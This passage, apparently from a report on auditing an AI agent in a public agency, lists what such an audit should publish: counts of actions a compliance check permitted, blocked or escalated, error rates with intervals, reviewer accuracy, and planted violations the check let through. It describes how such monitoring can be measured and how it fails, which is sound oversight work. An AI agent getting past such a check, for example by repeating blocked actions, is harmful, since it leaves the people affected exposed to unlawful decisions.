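The *Broiler Chicken* order requires the party that ran the search to hand over a table of every sampled document, with the expert's decision on each, along with copies of the missed documents that are not privileged. An agency usually can't publish claimants' files, but it can publish the counts. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the discovery software company Relativity, recommend writing down the sampling plan before the review begins. The plan should be public too, since an agency that can keep sampling until it likes the result can make almost any check look good. The audit should report:

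- the dates it covers, the types of action and the places whose law applied, and the versions of the agent, model and index
- how many actions the agent proposed, and how many the check permitted, blocked or escalated, with repeated attempts at the same action counted separately
- how many escalated actions staff approved
- how many decisions of each kind the reviewers examined, how the agency chose them, and how many turned out to be lawful, unlawful or unsettled
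- the unlawful share of permits, the false permission rate and the false block rate, each with a 95% interval and broken down by type of action
- who the reviewers were, what they could see, how often they disagreed and how they did on planted cases, with the estimates before and after any correction
- how many planted violations the check received, of which kinds, and how many it permitted
- for each false permission, the rule the check missed or misread, the step that failed, the harm, and whether the agency has repaid or otherwise compensated the people affected.
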